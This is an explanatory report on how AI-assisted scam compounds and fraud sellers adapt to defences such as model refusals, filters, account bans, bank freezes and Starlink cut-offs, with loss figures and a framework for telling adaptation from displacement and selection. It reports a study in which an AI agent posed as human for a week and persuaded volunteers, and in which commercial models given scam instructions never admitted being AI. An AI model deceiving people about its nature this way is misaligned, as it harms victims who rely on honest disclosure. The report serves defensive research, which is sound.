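# How fraud operations adapt to defences against AI misuse

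## Fraud operations and the defences they face

Online fraud is a business with staff, suppliers and managers, and much of it now uses artificial intelligence. A *fraud operation* is a group that obtains money by deception as a continuing business and divides the work among its members. Some find targets, others talk to them, and others take the payment and launder it. Generative AI models, which produce text, images, sound and video on request, help with many of these jobs. A *defence* is any measure that hinders fraud, whoever applies it. For example, an AI developer may ban an account, a bank may hold a transfer, and the police may raid a building.

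When offenders notice that part of a fraud has stopped working, they change that part or take the same fraud elsewhere, so a defence that blocks most attempts in its first week may block few a year later. How quickly this happens depends partly on what offenders can learn from a defence when it acts, which depends on the stage of the scam at which it acts.

### One scam from first message to payment

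Fake cryptocurrency investments cost Americans more than any other type of fraud in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Many of these frauds begin as a friendship or romance. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues spent 2022 to 2025 interviewing 145 insiders, most of them survivors of trafficking, and five victims. They divide the scam into three stages, which they call hook, line and sinker.

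In the hook, a worker sends a message that looks like a wrong number, or writes from the dating profile of a person who does not exist. AI can supply both the photographs and the life story. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Protecting Americans from China-Linked Scam Centers* (2026) points out that searching the web for a photograph's original no longer works if AI generated the photograph. In the first conversations, workers screen people by asking about their age, job, family and investing experience. They drop those who have little money or keep voicing doubts, and move the promising ones to an encrypted messaging app.

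The line stage lasts weeks or months. The worker writes to the victim every day, posing as someone wealthy and attentive, and gradually reveals a skill at investing. Most of the AI use that the insiders described happens at this stage. Workers use it to translate, rewrite clumsy drafts in a chosen tone, and suggest replies to the victim's messages. A Kenyan man trafficked to the KK Park compound in Myanmar said he used ChatGPT to pass as a Texas cattle rancher, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. If the victim asks for a video call, a colleague may appear briefly using face-swapping software.

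Once the victim trusts the persona, senior staff take over for the final stage, the sinker. They direct the victim to a fake trading platform that displays profits, and often allow a small withdrawal before pressing for larger sums. If the victim tries to take the money out, they demand invented taxes and fees until the victim runs out of money or gives up. Launderers move the proceeds through chains of cryptocurrency accounts. The FBI says some victims then lose more money to a second fraud that offers to recover their first loss.

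In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of staff worked on making contact with victims (the hook) and building their trust (the line). The other 13% handled taking the victims' money (the sinker), laundering, technology and management. AI therefore helps most with the stages that use the most labour. All 34 insiders whom the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, but these were people whom charities, survivor networks and field contacts could reach, and nobody knows how typical they are. Managers also use AI to write fake job advertisements and to search social media for people they might lure into the work.

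None of the insiders knew of a scam that ran entirely without people. They said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for model access, though newer models may already have changed that. The models' ability was perhaps a smaller obstacle than their cost. In a week-long experiment by the same researchers, 22 volunteers chatted with two partners, one human and one secretly an AI agent, and each partner finally asked them to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% and the humans 18%. The size of that gap is weak evidence because the trial was small, the humans were university staff with six hours' training, and the two partners recommended different apps. The finding that the agent kept up the pretence of being human for a week is more reliable.

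### Three kinds of operation

The scam above is typical of a *scam compound*, a guarded site where many workers, often trafficked, run online scams under managers. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. McPherson reported for Reuters in July 2026 that the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) had traced people from at least 80 countries and territories to compounds in the region.

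Scam compounds buy much of what they use. *Fraud-as-a-service* is the sale or rental to other criminals of tools such as phishing kits (ready-made imitations of real websites that collect passwords), face-swap software and stolen data. One seller of face-swapping software, quoted by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, advertised round-the-clock support and claimed installations at more than 1,000 compounds, a figure that may be exaggerated. Much of this trade passes through *guarantee marketplaces*, which hold the buyer's payment until the seller delivers and usually operate on the messaging service Telegram. Koroleva (2026) reports in *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* that UNODC sees criminal groups moving into such services because services leave fewer traces and are harder to seize than goods.

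In a repeated impersonation campaign, callers try the same pretence on many targets, posing for example as the bank's security team, a tax official or a relative in trouble. In July 2025 a Florida woman got a call in which an AI clone of her daughter's voice said she was in custody after a car accident and needed $15,000 for bail. Some scam compounds run campaigns like this, but a compound isn't required.

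The three kinds of fraud operation leave different evidence. People escape from compounds and describe them. Sellers have to advertise, so outsiders can follow their prices and stock. Impersonators leave messages and recordings with the people they tried to cheat.

### How much money is lost

Reported fraud losses are the total that victims told an agency they lost. Estimates also try to include unreported losses, and can be ten times as large. The main American counts come from the FBI and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency.

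| Source | What the figure covers | Kind | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | All internet crime in complaints to the bureau, 2025 | Reported | $20.9 billion |
| FBI | Cryptocurrency investment fraud, 2025 | Reported | $7.2 billion |
| FTC | All consumer fraud, 2025 | Reported | about $16 billion |
| FTC | Imposter scams, 2025 | Reported | $3.5 billion |
| FTC | All consumer fraud, 2024, allowing for underreporting | Estimate | up to $195.9 billion |
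| US Treasury, in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | American losses to scams based in Southeast Asia, 2024 | Estimate | at least $10 billion |
| UNODC, in McPherson | Scam losses in East Asia, Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand, 2025 | Estimate | $88.3–114.1 billion |

Adding the FBI and FTC totals would count some losses twice. The FTC's database draws on nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The UN range covers losses by residents of its region, so it leaves out American victims of Southeast Asian compounds. It also can't be compared with the UNODC (2024) estimate of $18–37 billion for 2023 to calculate a growth rate, because that estimate covers only East and Southeast Asia.

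It is harder to say how much of this involves AI. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of that. The count depends on victims noticing the AI, and the FBI thinks many don't. The victim of a romance scam, for example, has no way of telling which sentences a model drafted. The true share is probably a good deal higher, but no one has measured it.

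### The defences, in the order an operation meets them

An operation that writes with a commercial AI model faces *misuse safeguards*, the defences a developer puts on its own model, before it reaches any victim. The quickest safeguard is refusal, where the model declines a request or a filter blocks it. The developer can judge only the text of the conversation, and in a romance scam most of that text is innocent. Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial filters over 250 artificial conversations from the hook and line stages. Llama Guard 3, a filter made by Meta, flagged 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams, which contained threats and deadlines, but only 2% of the romance scams, and those few flags were for harmless remarks. The filters are now old and an AI model wrote the test conversations, so the exact rates matter less than the reason for the failure. Friendly messages look the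 same whatever their purpose. A refusal teaches the offender a lot with little effort, because it comes within seconds and concerns one particular wording.

Developers can also review an account's whole history and ban it. Dozens of romantic personas in one account are much harder to explain than one affectionate message in Spanish. But developers can see only what happens on their own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes offenders who combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and who may use different models at different points in their work. A banned user has to guess what led to the ban, which gets easier when a developer publishes a report on the operations it has caught.

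Phone networks, social media companies and advertising platforms carry scam messages to their targets. They can see how many strangers an account contacts and how many of them complain, even where encryption hides the words. In the FTC's data for 2025, text messages were the most common way of making contact, and scams that began on social media caused the largest losses, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. Platforms lose sight of the scam early because scammers routinely move the target to a private app. When a platform removes a profile, the operation knows which one, and a group that runs hundreds of profiles can compare those removed with those still running.

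Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and some platforms, where offenders need accounts, use identity checks. These checks ask for a document and often a live image of a face, and deepfake detection software tests whether that image, or a voice, is synthetic. People on video calls judge this themselves by looking and listening for *warning signs*, features by which people or software recognise a fraud. The FBI mentions lips out of sync with the speech and coughs that do not match the picture. Whoever runs the check sees only one document or call, without the history behind it. The offender usually learns immediately whether the forgery passed.

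Banks can see the payment, the customer's habits and some information about the receiving account, but they cannot see the weeks of conversation between the customer and the offender. The customer is also often sincerely trying to send the money. When a bank blocks the transfer, the customer complains to the offender and may well repeat what the bank asked.

After a payment has left, the FBI can ask banks to freeze it. In 2025 it did so in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million, or 58% of the $1.16 billion at stake. That rate covers only cases that reached the FBI team handling these requests. The amount frozen equals about 3% of all losses reported to the bureau that year, and banks cannot call back cryptocurrency. Offenders do not always know about a freeze. In March 2025 the team froze an account that had received $1.3 million from a home buyer in Missouri. A month later fraudsters, apparently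 unaware of that case, induced a city office in Oregon to send more than $6 million to the same account, and the banks caught the payment in time because of the earlier freeze. Warnings to victims are even harder for offenders to notice. In 2025 FBI agents contacted 3,780 people in the middle of cryptocurrency investment scams, 78% of whom had suspected nothing. To the scammer, a victim who has been warned must look much like one who has lost interest.

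Takedowns and arrests come last. Investigators can combine evidence from servers, bank records, seized phones and witnesses, which gives them the fullest picture anyone gets, but only months or years after the fraud. The FBI counted about 175 arrests at fraudulent call centres in 2025 from joint operations with Indian police. Indictments and press releases later make part of the evidence public, though some offenders get earlier warning. US prosecutors allege that the Prince Group, which they accuse of running scam centres across Cambodia, bribed Chinese security officials for advance notice of raids.

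No defender sees the whole sequence. In the US government alone, at least 13 agencies work against scams, each largely on its own, according to *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (2026), testimony from the GAO, the congressional audit office. A large operation, however, meets nearly all of these defences and sees the result each time.

### Safeguards on models and defences against AI-made fraud

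Discussions of "AI safeguards" against fraud often conflate two kinds of defence. Misuse safeguards limit what one company's model will do for a fraudster. Defences against AI-made fraud, such as deepfake detection at a bank, try to catch fraudulent content regardless of which model made it.

If an operation buys face-swapping software from a criminal seller and runs it on its own machines, no developer can refuse the request, but a bank's detector may still catch the fake video call. When an operation uses a model to translate a love letter, the model's developer has the text, but the bank never sees it. Even proof that AI wrote the letter would be weak evidence of fraud, since many honest people also write with AI.

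Disclosure, the expectation that a model will admit to being an AI, depends on both the developer, who builds it in, and the victim, who would have to ask. Gressel and colleagues gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the instructions used for their human-seeming agent, then asked each model five plain questions, such as whether it was a bot, 20 times over. None of the models ever admitted to being an AI. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

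Results for developers' safeguards do not carry over to defences against fraud itself, or the reverse. A new model that refuses twice as many scam requests as the old one is harder to misuse, but fraud may not fall, because the operation can turn to another supplier. When a bank's detector misses a face swap, the miss is not evidence about any developer's safeguards. Freezing a bank account works equally well whether a model or a person wrote the scam letter.

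## Adaptation, displacement and selection

Suppose a bank's filter stops half of all fraudulent payments in January and only a third in December. Fraudsters may have learned to get round it, but the same fall would appear if the filter had driven the clumsiest fraudsters out of business and left the ones it was never good at catching. Alternatively, the bank's losses might fall over the year while customers of another bank lose more.

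In *adaptation*, an operation changes in response to a defence and regains some of what the defence took away. In *displacement*, blocked fraud moves to another place, target, tool, channel or offender. In *selection*, a defence removes some kinds of offender more than others, which changes the mix of offenders even though no individual offender has learned anything.

Selection does not require anyone to make a decision. Adaptation and displacement overlap. A gang that moves its office across a border after a raid has done both. A gang that rewords its messages to get past a filter has adapted without displacing the fraud. If police jail a gang and a rival takes over its victims, the fraud has moved to another offender, though the jailed gang did not adapt.

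Adaptation, displacement and selection also need different remedies. Secrecy about what triggered a block can slow adaptation, but it doesn't help when fraud moves to another bank's customers, because that bank needs its own defence. If the remaining offenders are the careful ones whom the filter was never likely to catch, the defender needs a different filter.

### A test for adaptation

A change in an operation's behaviour counts as adaptation if it meets four conditions:

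1. A defence acted on the operation, or the operation learned that it was about to.
2. The operation's behaviour changed afterwards.
3. The change answers that defence in particular, by getting round the obstacle it created.
4. The operation regained some function it had lost, such as internet access, working accounts or income.

The first condition allows for warnings because large operations often get them. Huione, the Cambodian group behind the largest guarantee marketplace at the time, took a stake in a rival before Telegram banned Huione's market.

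The third condition is the hardest to establish because criminal businesses also improve for the same reasons legal ones do. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission presents the compounds' use of AI as a way of staying ahead of crackdowns, including the American sanctions and indictments of autumn 2025. Yet it reports that security analysts saw scammers using ChatGPT to invent romantic personas within weeks of its release in November 2022. A tool that lets one worker write to more people in better English would be profitable even if there were no police. The crackdowns may have hastened its adoption, but showing that would require figures on its use before and after them.

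The romance-investment scam began partly as a sales technique. *China-Linked Transnational Organized Crime in Southeast Asia* (Tower, 2025), testimony by the Myanmar director of the United States Institute of Peace, traces it to online casinos that Chinese groups ran from abroad. By 2016 tens of thousands of gambling sites were struggling to find new customers in China, and their marketers began befriending people online to get them to open accounts. In 2017 some groups kept the method but replaced the casino with a fake investment platform, which took far more money from each person. Competition for customers and Chinese campaigns against online gambling both contributed to the change.

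The pandemic then emptied the physical casinos. *Scamland Myanmar* (Ruser, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes how casino owners used the idle buildings for online fraud. When travel resumed and customers returned, many complexes outside Myanmar went back to gambling.

The effect of a change on an operation's costs can help explain why the operation made it. A better translation tool saves money, which is reason enough to adopt it. If an operation does something that makes its work slower or more expensive, such as leaving a town with mains electricity for a jungle clearing with generators, it is probably responding to outside pressure. That pressure may not come from anyone fighting fraud, though. In Myanmar, it may well have come from the civil war.

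Under the fourth condition, a gang that changes its software after an account ban but still can't work has reacted without adapting, because it hasn't recovered any of the ability it lost.

### Selection without learning

Selection alone can lower a defence's block rate (the share of fraudulent attempts it stops), and the drop looks like evidence of adaptation. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how this happens.

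A hundred crews send fraudulent messages, 50 of them careless and 50 careful. In each round, a filter removes 80% of the careless crews and 20% of the careful ones. Every crew makes one attempt per round, so the share of crews removed equals the block rate. Removed crews stay out, no new crews replace them, and the survivors don't change how they operate.

| Round | Careless crews | Careful crews | Crews removed | Block rate |
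|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 50 | 40 careless + 10 careful = 50 | 50 of 100, or 50% |
| Second | 10 | 40 | 8 careless + 8 careful = 16 | 16 of 50, or 32% |

In a third round the block rate would fall to about 24%, and it would keep falling towards 20%, the rate for careful crews. Each type of crew runs the same risk as before, but a manager who watched only the block rate would conclude that the crews were learning to beat the filter. The filter is working rather well, since the number of active crews has dropped from 100 to 34 in two rounds.

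A defender has to follow the same crews over time to tell selection from adaptation. If the filter had caught 20% of the careful crews in the first round and only 10% of them in the second, some of those crews would have learned to evade it. Most defenders can't follow crews reliably because they don't know which attempts come from the same crew. New crews also affect the block rate. If 50 arrived after the first round, half of them careless, the block rate in the second round would be 41%, and a defender might mistakenly conclude that the existing crews were learning slowly.

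Police raids on scam compounds may also select for groups with good connections. Ruser quotes a village administrator near Muse, on Myanmar's border with China, who accused the authorities of arresting minor figures for show and protecting the important ones. If that is right, the groups left after a raid are better connected than those before it, so the next raid would achieve less even if nobody had changed their methods. However, this is one person's account and includes no numbers.

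### China's crackdown and American victims

Chinese criminal groups have long relocated under pressure. By Tower's account, a Chinese campaign against online gambling in 2006 sent operators to Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Crackdowns in the Philippines between 2014 and 2016 sent many on to Cambodia, and a later crackdown in Cambodia sent them to Myanmar's border with Thailand. Their first victims were mostly Chinese speakers, but more recently the groups have turned to Americans, a shift that many analysts now blame on China's police.

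In March 2021 China's Ministry of Public Security released a video of men arrested for fraud in Myanmar chanting "Chinese don't scam Chinese". A few months later the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion against fraud committed from abroad on people in China. It appeared to leave out foreign victims. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, fraud groups began targeting foreigners almost immediately, and some adopted the chant as a motto. China also tightened controls on banks, social media and travel to parts of Southeast Asia, which Tower says made Chinese people much more expensive to defraud.

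The largest blow came in late 2023, when insurgents with historical ties to China captured Laukkai, a scam hub on the Chinese border, and began to dismantle its compounds. Within weeks, more than 40,000 Chinese citizens returned to China from the area, nearly 3,000 of them wanted by the police, according to Ruser.

In 2024 China reported that losses to scams had fallen by 30% in a year. Tower compares this with a 42% rise in American losses to the Southeast Asian groups, from over $3.5 billion to about $5 billion. Tower gives no amount for the Chinese losses, so readers can't tell from the testimony whether the American increase was larger or smaller than the Chinese decrease.

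The American estimates have also changed substantially. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Crossroads of Competition* (2025) gave at least $5 billion for 2024, and four months later the commission cited a government estimate twice that size. In Senate testimony, DeSombre (2026) of the US State Department gave an initial figure of $12.5 billion for 2025.

| Losses | Year | Amount or change | Source |
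|---|---|---|---|
| China, all scams | 2024 | down 30% on 2023 | Tower |
| US, to Southeast Asian groups | 2023 | over $3.5 billion | Tower |
| US, to Southeast Asian groups | 2024 | about $5 billion | Tower |
| US, to Southeast Asian groups | 2024 | at least $10 billion | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission |
| US, to Southeast Asian groups | 2025 | $12.5 billion, reported losses only | DeSombre |

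Most of the apparent near-tripling of losses, from $3.5 billion in 2023 to $10 billion in 2024, comes from a change in the estimate. Accounts of one hearing also don't fit the older series. IANS's *US targets global scam hubs as losses soar* reports that American losses in 2025 were three times their 2023 level, which implies about $4.2 billion for 2023 rather than $3.5 billion.

Fraud against Americans was growing anyway. Reported losses to all internet crime rose by 33% from 2023 to 2024 in the FBI's data, according to the Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?*, so a 42% rise in losses to Southeast Asian groups is not far above the general trend. In the FBI's own categories, losses to cryptocurrency investment schemes grew by 24% from 2024 to 2025, and losses to all internet crime grew by 26%. Weatherby's *To counter online scams and fraud, address consumer vulnerabilities* gives the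 2024 totals as $5.8 billion and $16.6 billion. A sudden transfer of fraud from China to America should have produced a larger jump than either comparison shows. Both comparisons could still miss a gradual shift, because the general trend also includes money lost to the compounds.

China certainly acted, which meets one of the four conditions. Whether the case meets the condition on timing depends on which action is meant. Quaggin (2026), in *China’s cyberscam crackdown pushed syndicates to target Americans*, reports analysts' view that the groups increasingly turned to Americans after the 2023 crackdown. But the Commission says the groups turned to foreigners in 2021, and Tower says they began targeting Americans in early 2022. The events of 2023 may therefore have sped up a shift that had already begun.

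The third condition has the best evidence. The threat from Chinese police depended on the victim's nationality, so scammers could reduce it by choosing foreign victims. This still works for scammers inside China, where the Commission says returnees from the compounds are opening small operations that target only foreigners. China prosecuted about 78,000 people for online fraud in 2024, 54% more than the year before, but foreign victims almost never complain to Chinese police. Four men arrested in an apartment in Jiangxi Province proudly told police that they had only ever targeted Japanese victims. The Commission knows of at least 40 court cases about such operations. Some compounds also avoid Chinese AI models, which suggests the same fear of China's police. In July 2024 the Supreme People's Court made clear that defrauding foreigners is also a crime, but the Commission says enforcement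 remains rare.

Nobody has shown how much income the groups recovered by switching, so it is unclear whether the fourth condition is met. Tower also gives several other possible causes of the switch. During the pandemic, China called its citizens home, and the groups lost most of their workers. The trafficked workers who replaced them came from all over the world and could defraud people all over the world. China's ban on cryptocurrency also made it harder to defraud Chinese people. The groups might have turned to rich foreign countries for these reasons even if Chinese police had cared equally about every victim. Later, AI translation made foreign victims cheaper to reach.

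The crackdown very probably changed whom some groups chose to defraud, but how much it contributed to the increase in American losses is unknown. To estimate that, researchers would have to compare groups that once depended on Chinese victims with groups that never did, or obtain the groups' own records. The available sources are also less independent than they look. Tower testified to the Commission, whose later work cites him repeatedly, and the figure for China's losses comes from the Chinese government, which, as Tower says, publicises its successes against scams.

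### The raids on the Thai border and the Starlink cut-offs

Myanmar's border with Thailand offers better evidence of what operators do after a disruption, because satellites photograph the compounds and the phones inside them leave traces. Many compounds around the border town of Myawaddy got their electricity and internet from Thailand until it cut them off in February 2025. The operators then turned to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service.

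The compounds adapted quickly. Ruser reports in *The Monthly Roundup* that satellite images taken two weeks after the cut showed more than 1,000 Starlink dishes on the roofs of KK Park, one of the largest compounds. By May, Thai intelligence counted over 2,000. Dishes don't prove that anyone is online, but the Stimson Center reports that device data from the International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking charity, showed 2,492 Starlink connections at eight large compounds in April 2025, more than double the number a year earlier.

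This is close to a textbook case of adaptation. Thailand cut the connection, the operators installed a replacement that Thailand didn't control, and the compounds got back online. But Starlink was already common in the compounds before the cut, so part of the growth would have happened anyway. When Thailand also restricted supplies, compounds began to get them from Hpa-An, a city controlled by Myanmar's military government, instead of from the Thai town of Mae Sot, according to Ruser.

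In mid-October 2025 Myanmar's army raided KK Park, and on 21 October SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink kits near suspected compounds. Both actions achieved less than the publicity suggested. About 100 buildings at KK Park were damaged by early November, but three-quarters of the site looked intact from above, according to Malay Mail's *Scam crackdown slashes Starlink connections in Myanmar* (2025). A month later most buildings were still wholly or partly intact, The Durango Herald reported. The Stimson Center mentions reports that SpaceX missed some kits at KK Park and at another compound. Myanmar Witness' *Scam Compounds in Myanmar* (2026) cites victims who said the bosses knew of the raids in advance and moved their operations nearby. A few hundred people reportedly left KK Park and turned up on 23 October at a compound three kilometres away.

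In June 2026 the news agency AP and the American television programme FRONTLINE reported that at least 25 new compounds had been built since the crackdown, and that at least 13 of them had used Starlink. ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), which carries the main AP story, places the new sites deep inside Myanmar and dates the Starlink connections to between early March and the end of May. The data cover only a sample of devices, so the other compounds may have used Starlink too.

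The building boom started long before the raids, so the new compounds can't simply be attributed to them. Using satellite images, Ruser found that the built-up area of the compounds along the Thai border had grown by an average of 13.5 acres a month since the coup of 2021. After Thailand's cut-off in February 2025, construction resumed at several compounds within weeks, according to The Japan Times (2025). Raids early that year had released more than 7,000 workers. Even so, the nonprofit C4ADS found building or expansion since January at 14 of 21 compounds around Myawaddy, including KK Park, according to PBS's *Myanmar has declared a zero tolerance policy for cyberscams*.

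The move inland had also begun before the raid on KK Park in October 2025. Ruser wrote that September that it had accelerated, and pointed to a compound with about 100 Starlink terminals some 200 kilometres from the Thai border. In *Scam centres growing ‘exponentially’ despite Myanmar crackdown*, Hogan, Fankhauser and Fell mention a newer compound that appeared in 2024. Myanmar Witness gives Qingsong Park, south of Myawaddy, as an example of a site that took in people from KK Park. The site grew a great deal between the two satellite images it compares, but the earlier image dates from April 2025, six months before the raid, so builders may have finished much of the work before the raid took place.

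ASPI had located 27 compounds in Myawaddy township before the raids, so 25 new ones in about eight months looks like an acceleration, at least in number. The comparison is rough because the two counts come from different organisations and cover different areas. Myanmar Witness, which includes less certain cases, lists 102 suspected sites in the whole country. The new sites may also be much smaller than KK Park, where up to 25,000 people worked.

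Moving a compound away from the border is a response to a defence, because it puts the compound out of sight of Thailand and out of reach of its police. But the war can also cause compounds to move. Burma News International's *Cyber Scam Operations Relocate to DKBA-Controlled Territory Amid Escalating Border Clashes* attributes a move in September 2026 to fighting between the army and a resistance coalition. Two months earlier, Burma News International's *Telecom Scam Operations Relocate to Three Pagoda Pass Amid Crackdown Pressure* attributed another move to warnings from the military government to the leaders of the local militia. Satellite images would not show this difference in cause.

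The images also don't show who runs the new sites. If the sites belong to groups that fled KK Park, those groups have adapted. If other groups filled the gap left by the raids, the fraud has moved to other offenders. If the operators would have built there anyway, the raids did not cause the construction.

The same caution applies to *recovery time*, the time from a disruption until activity returns to the level expected without it. The industry was growing fast before October 2025, so returning to its size that month would not be a full recovery. Eric Heintz of the International Justice Mission looked at the damage to KK Park that autumn and thought nobody could restart there on the same scale, but he didn't know whether the activity would move elsewhere. The new compounds make it likely that a good deal of it did, but they don't show how much.

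The 13 compounds on Starlink prove that SpaceX's action in October did not keep new compounds off its network, but not that operators got the disabled kits working again, because new sites can use new kits. National figures don't help much. Starlink's share of Myanmar's internet users fell from as much as 14% in the summer of 2025 to under 7% by 10 November, but Malay Mail dates the start of the fall to the end of September, three weeks before SpaceX's announcement. By June 2026, AP found, Starlink was again the country's largest provider. All these figures include ordinary users, who depend on Starlink because the military blocks other connections.

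In mid-2026 Starlink deactivated more than 20% of the active terminals in Myanmar, by service providers' estimates, which also cut off civilians and resistance fighters, according to DVB's *Starlink disruptions hit Myanmar amid crackdown on cyber scam hubs*. In August, compounds south of Myawaddy switched from Starlink to fibre-optic cables from the town, according to local sources in Burma News International's *Border Scam Centers Switch to Cable Internet as Starlink Signal Fails*. If those sources are right, this case meets all four conditions. The satellite signal failed, the operators switched to a connection that SpaceX couldn't turn off, and they kept their fast internet. Eighteen months earlier, compounds had turned to satellites because they lost their Thai cables.

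The evidence about cause is fairly strong for internet connections, because a connection fails on a known day and a replacement with a clear purpose appears soon afterwards. It is weak for new compounds, because they take months to build and their builders may have had several reasons.

The move inland has also affected the people who work in the compounds. Ruser told Hogan and colleagues that remote compounds have few willing workers nearby, so they rely more on trafficking, and that their captives suffer more torture and get less medical care.

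### How often crime moves elsewhere

Criminologists' evidence on locks, street lighting and cameras mostly contradicts the long-standing objection that such measures only displace crime, although these two cases might suggest that this is true of fraud. The best-known review, *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), covers 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, meaning measures that make a particular crime harder to commit in a particular setting.

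The evaluations contained 574 separate checks for side effects, such as whether burglary rose in the streets next to a protected area. Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26% of the checks. In 27%, crime also fell where the measure did not apply, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Thirteen studies had enough data to compare the crime that moved nearby with the crime prevented, and where crime did move, usually less moved than was prevented.

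The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which holds the evaluations, advises treating these numbers as a general guide. It points out that the 102 evaluations came from a collection of more than 200, and that the rest had not looked for side effects. Reviewers also recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, which is weaker than showing that the same offenders moved. The 26% figure is therefore not the chance that any given measure displaces crime.

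Checking only the next few streets would also miss offenders who travelled further. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits (2014)* looked at larger areas and a wider range of measures, and again found no significant overall displacement, but no significant spread of benefits either. The evidence against automatic displacement is therefore stronger than the evidence that benefits spread.

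There are good reasons to expect more displacement in online fraud than in crimes such as burglary. A burglar who gives up on one street has to travel to another and get to know it. A scam compound can switch to victims in another country without relocating, provided its workers can write the language, and AI has made that much easier. Its owners have also spent money on buildings and pay a militia for the land, so they can't easily stop and wait for a better opportunity.

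Displacement is also harder to detect online. The evaluators in Guerette and Bowers's review could count burglaries in neighbouring areas. A fraud that a British bank blocks may reappear in Canada, in another language or as another type of scam, and whoever evaluates the bank's defence will probably never see it. If an evaluation checks only the bank's own customers and finds no displacement, that is very weak evidence that none occurred.

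Online fraud operations still need a suitable physical base. Ruser lists a rented building, computers, electricity, an internet connection and police who ignore the operation. Tower reports that groups tried to set up in Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, but the authorities fairly quickly shut down any sizable operation. The benefits of a defence can also spread to other targets online, as when the FBI's freeze in the Missouri case later protected the city office in Oregon.

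The percentages from street crime therefore probably don't apply to fraud, but the warning against assuming total displacement still does. To use invented numbers again, if a defence stops 100 frauds and 60 of them reappear elsewhere, it has still prevented 40. To find the real figure, an evaluator would have to decide where the blocked fraud is likely to go before the defence starts, and begin counting there as well.

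## How scam compounds learn from being blocked

When Thailand cut the internet cables to the compounds around Myawaddy, everyone inside could tell what had gone wrong. Most blocks are harder to recognise. If a worker's messages stop getting replies, the cause could be a spam filter, a clumsy script or a public holiday. To adapt to a block, somebody has to identify it, find a way round it and get hundreds of workers to change how they work.

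### From a blocked attempt to a new routine

This learning takes five steps, and different people carry them out.

| Step | What happens | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | A message, profile, payment or request to a model meets a defence | Workers, or senior staff in the final stage of the scam |
| Signal | An account disappears, a model refuses, fewer people reply or less money arrives | Workers see bans and refusals; team leaders see falling totals |
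| Diagnosis | Someone guesses what set off the defence | Team leaders, technical staff or the seller of a tool |
| Change | Someone alters the wording, the account, the software or the cover story | Workers for a phrase; technical staff or sellers for software |
| Spread | Other workers adopt the change | Managers, through scripts and training; sellers, through updates |

The last column is partly inference. Insiders have described who writes the scripts and who follows them, but nobody appears to have traced one block through all five steps.

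The idea of such a cycle is older than generative AI. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) divides an attack on the social network into four phases. In Attack, the defender has not yet detected the attackers. In Detect, the defender has spotted them but is still preparing a response. In Defense, the response works and the attackers have yet to react. In Mutate, the attackers have noticed the response and are changing their methods, after which the cycle starts again. The attackers have the advantage during Attack and Detect, so the defender tries to shorten those phases and lengthen the other two. Of the five steps, the signal ends Defense, and diagnosis, change and spread make up Mutate.

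Facebook lengthened the Defense phase by hiding its response. The owner of a suspected phishing account could still see the messages sent from it, but the intended victims could not. To lengthen the Mutate phase, Facebook judged attackers by features that were harder to change. When it filtered phishing messages by their predictable wording, the attackers disguised the text, which is easy. When it also checked the network addresses the messages came from, the attackers had to route them through hijacked computers around the world. Stein and colleagues also preferred using a rough filter immediately to waiting a day for a better one, because an attack can grow from 1,000 users to 100,000 in that time.

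A compound sends so many messages that a platform can't hide a block from it for long. Deccan Chronicle's *Story of Kerala Man Trafficked to AI-Integrated Scam Centre in Myanmar* (2026), an AP report, describes the work of Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man who had to pose online as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman. He said he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted some 50,000 people in a month, or more than 1,600 a day. Most of them presumably never got past the first message.

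Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker's first message goes to 1,600 people a day and 5% of them reply, which makes 80 replies. Chance alone would rarely push the count below 60. If a platform silently hid half the messages, the count would drop to about 40, and a team leader would notice the same day. Payments are too rare to give such a clear signal. A team that takes money from an average of four people a month would, by chance alone, take money from two or fewer in about one month out of four. A defence that silently protected half of those victims could therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

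Scam operations often don't investigate why something failed, because starting again is cheaper. Gressel and colleagues found that scammers often paid $70 to $100 to set up a profile with somebody else's identity. A Chinese trafficking victim told them that a ready-made fake trading site cost a little over $200. One scam victim may lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. An operation that loses a profile can therefore buy another, and investigating the loss is only worthwhile when the replacements keep disappearing too.

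The same goes for individual conversations. In scambaiting, people or software pose as victims to waste scammers' time and collect evidence. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) describes scammers who drop a conversation once it looks suspicious or unprofitable. A scammer who does so has avoided one trap, but may have learned nothing that would help with the next. According to the paper, how scammers adapt their strategies to scambaiters remains largely unexplored.

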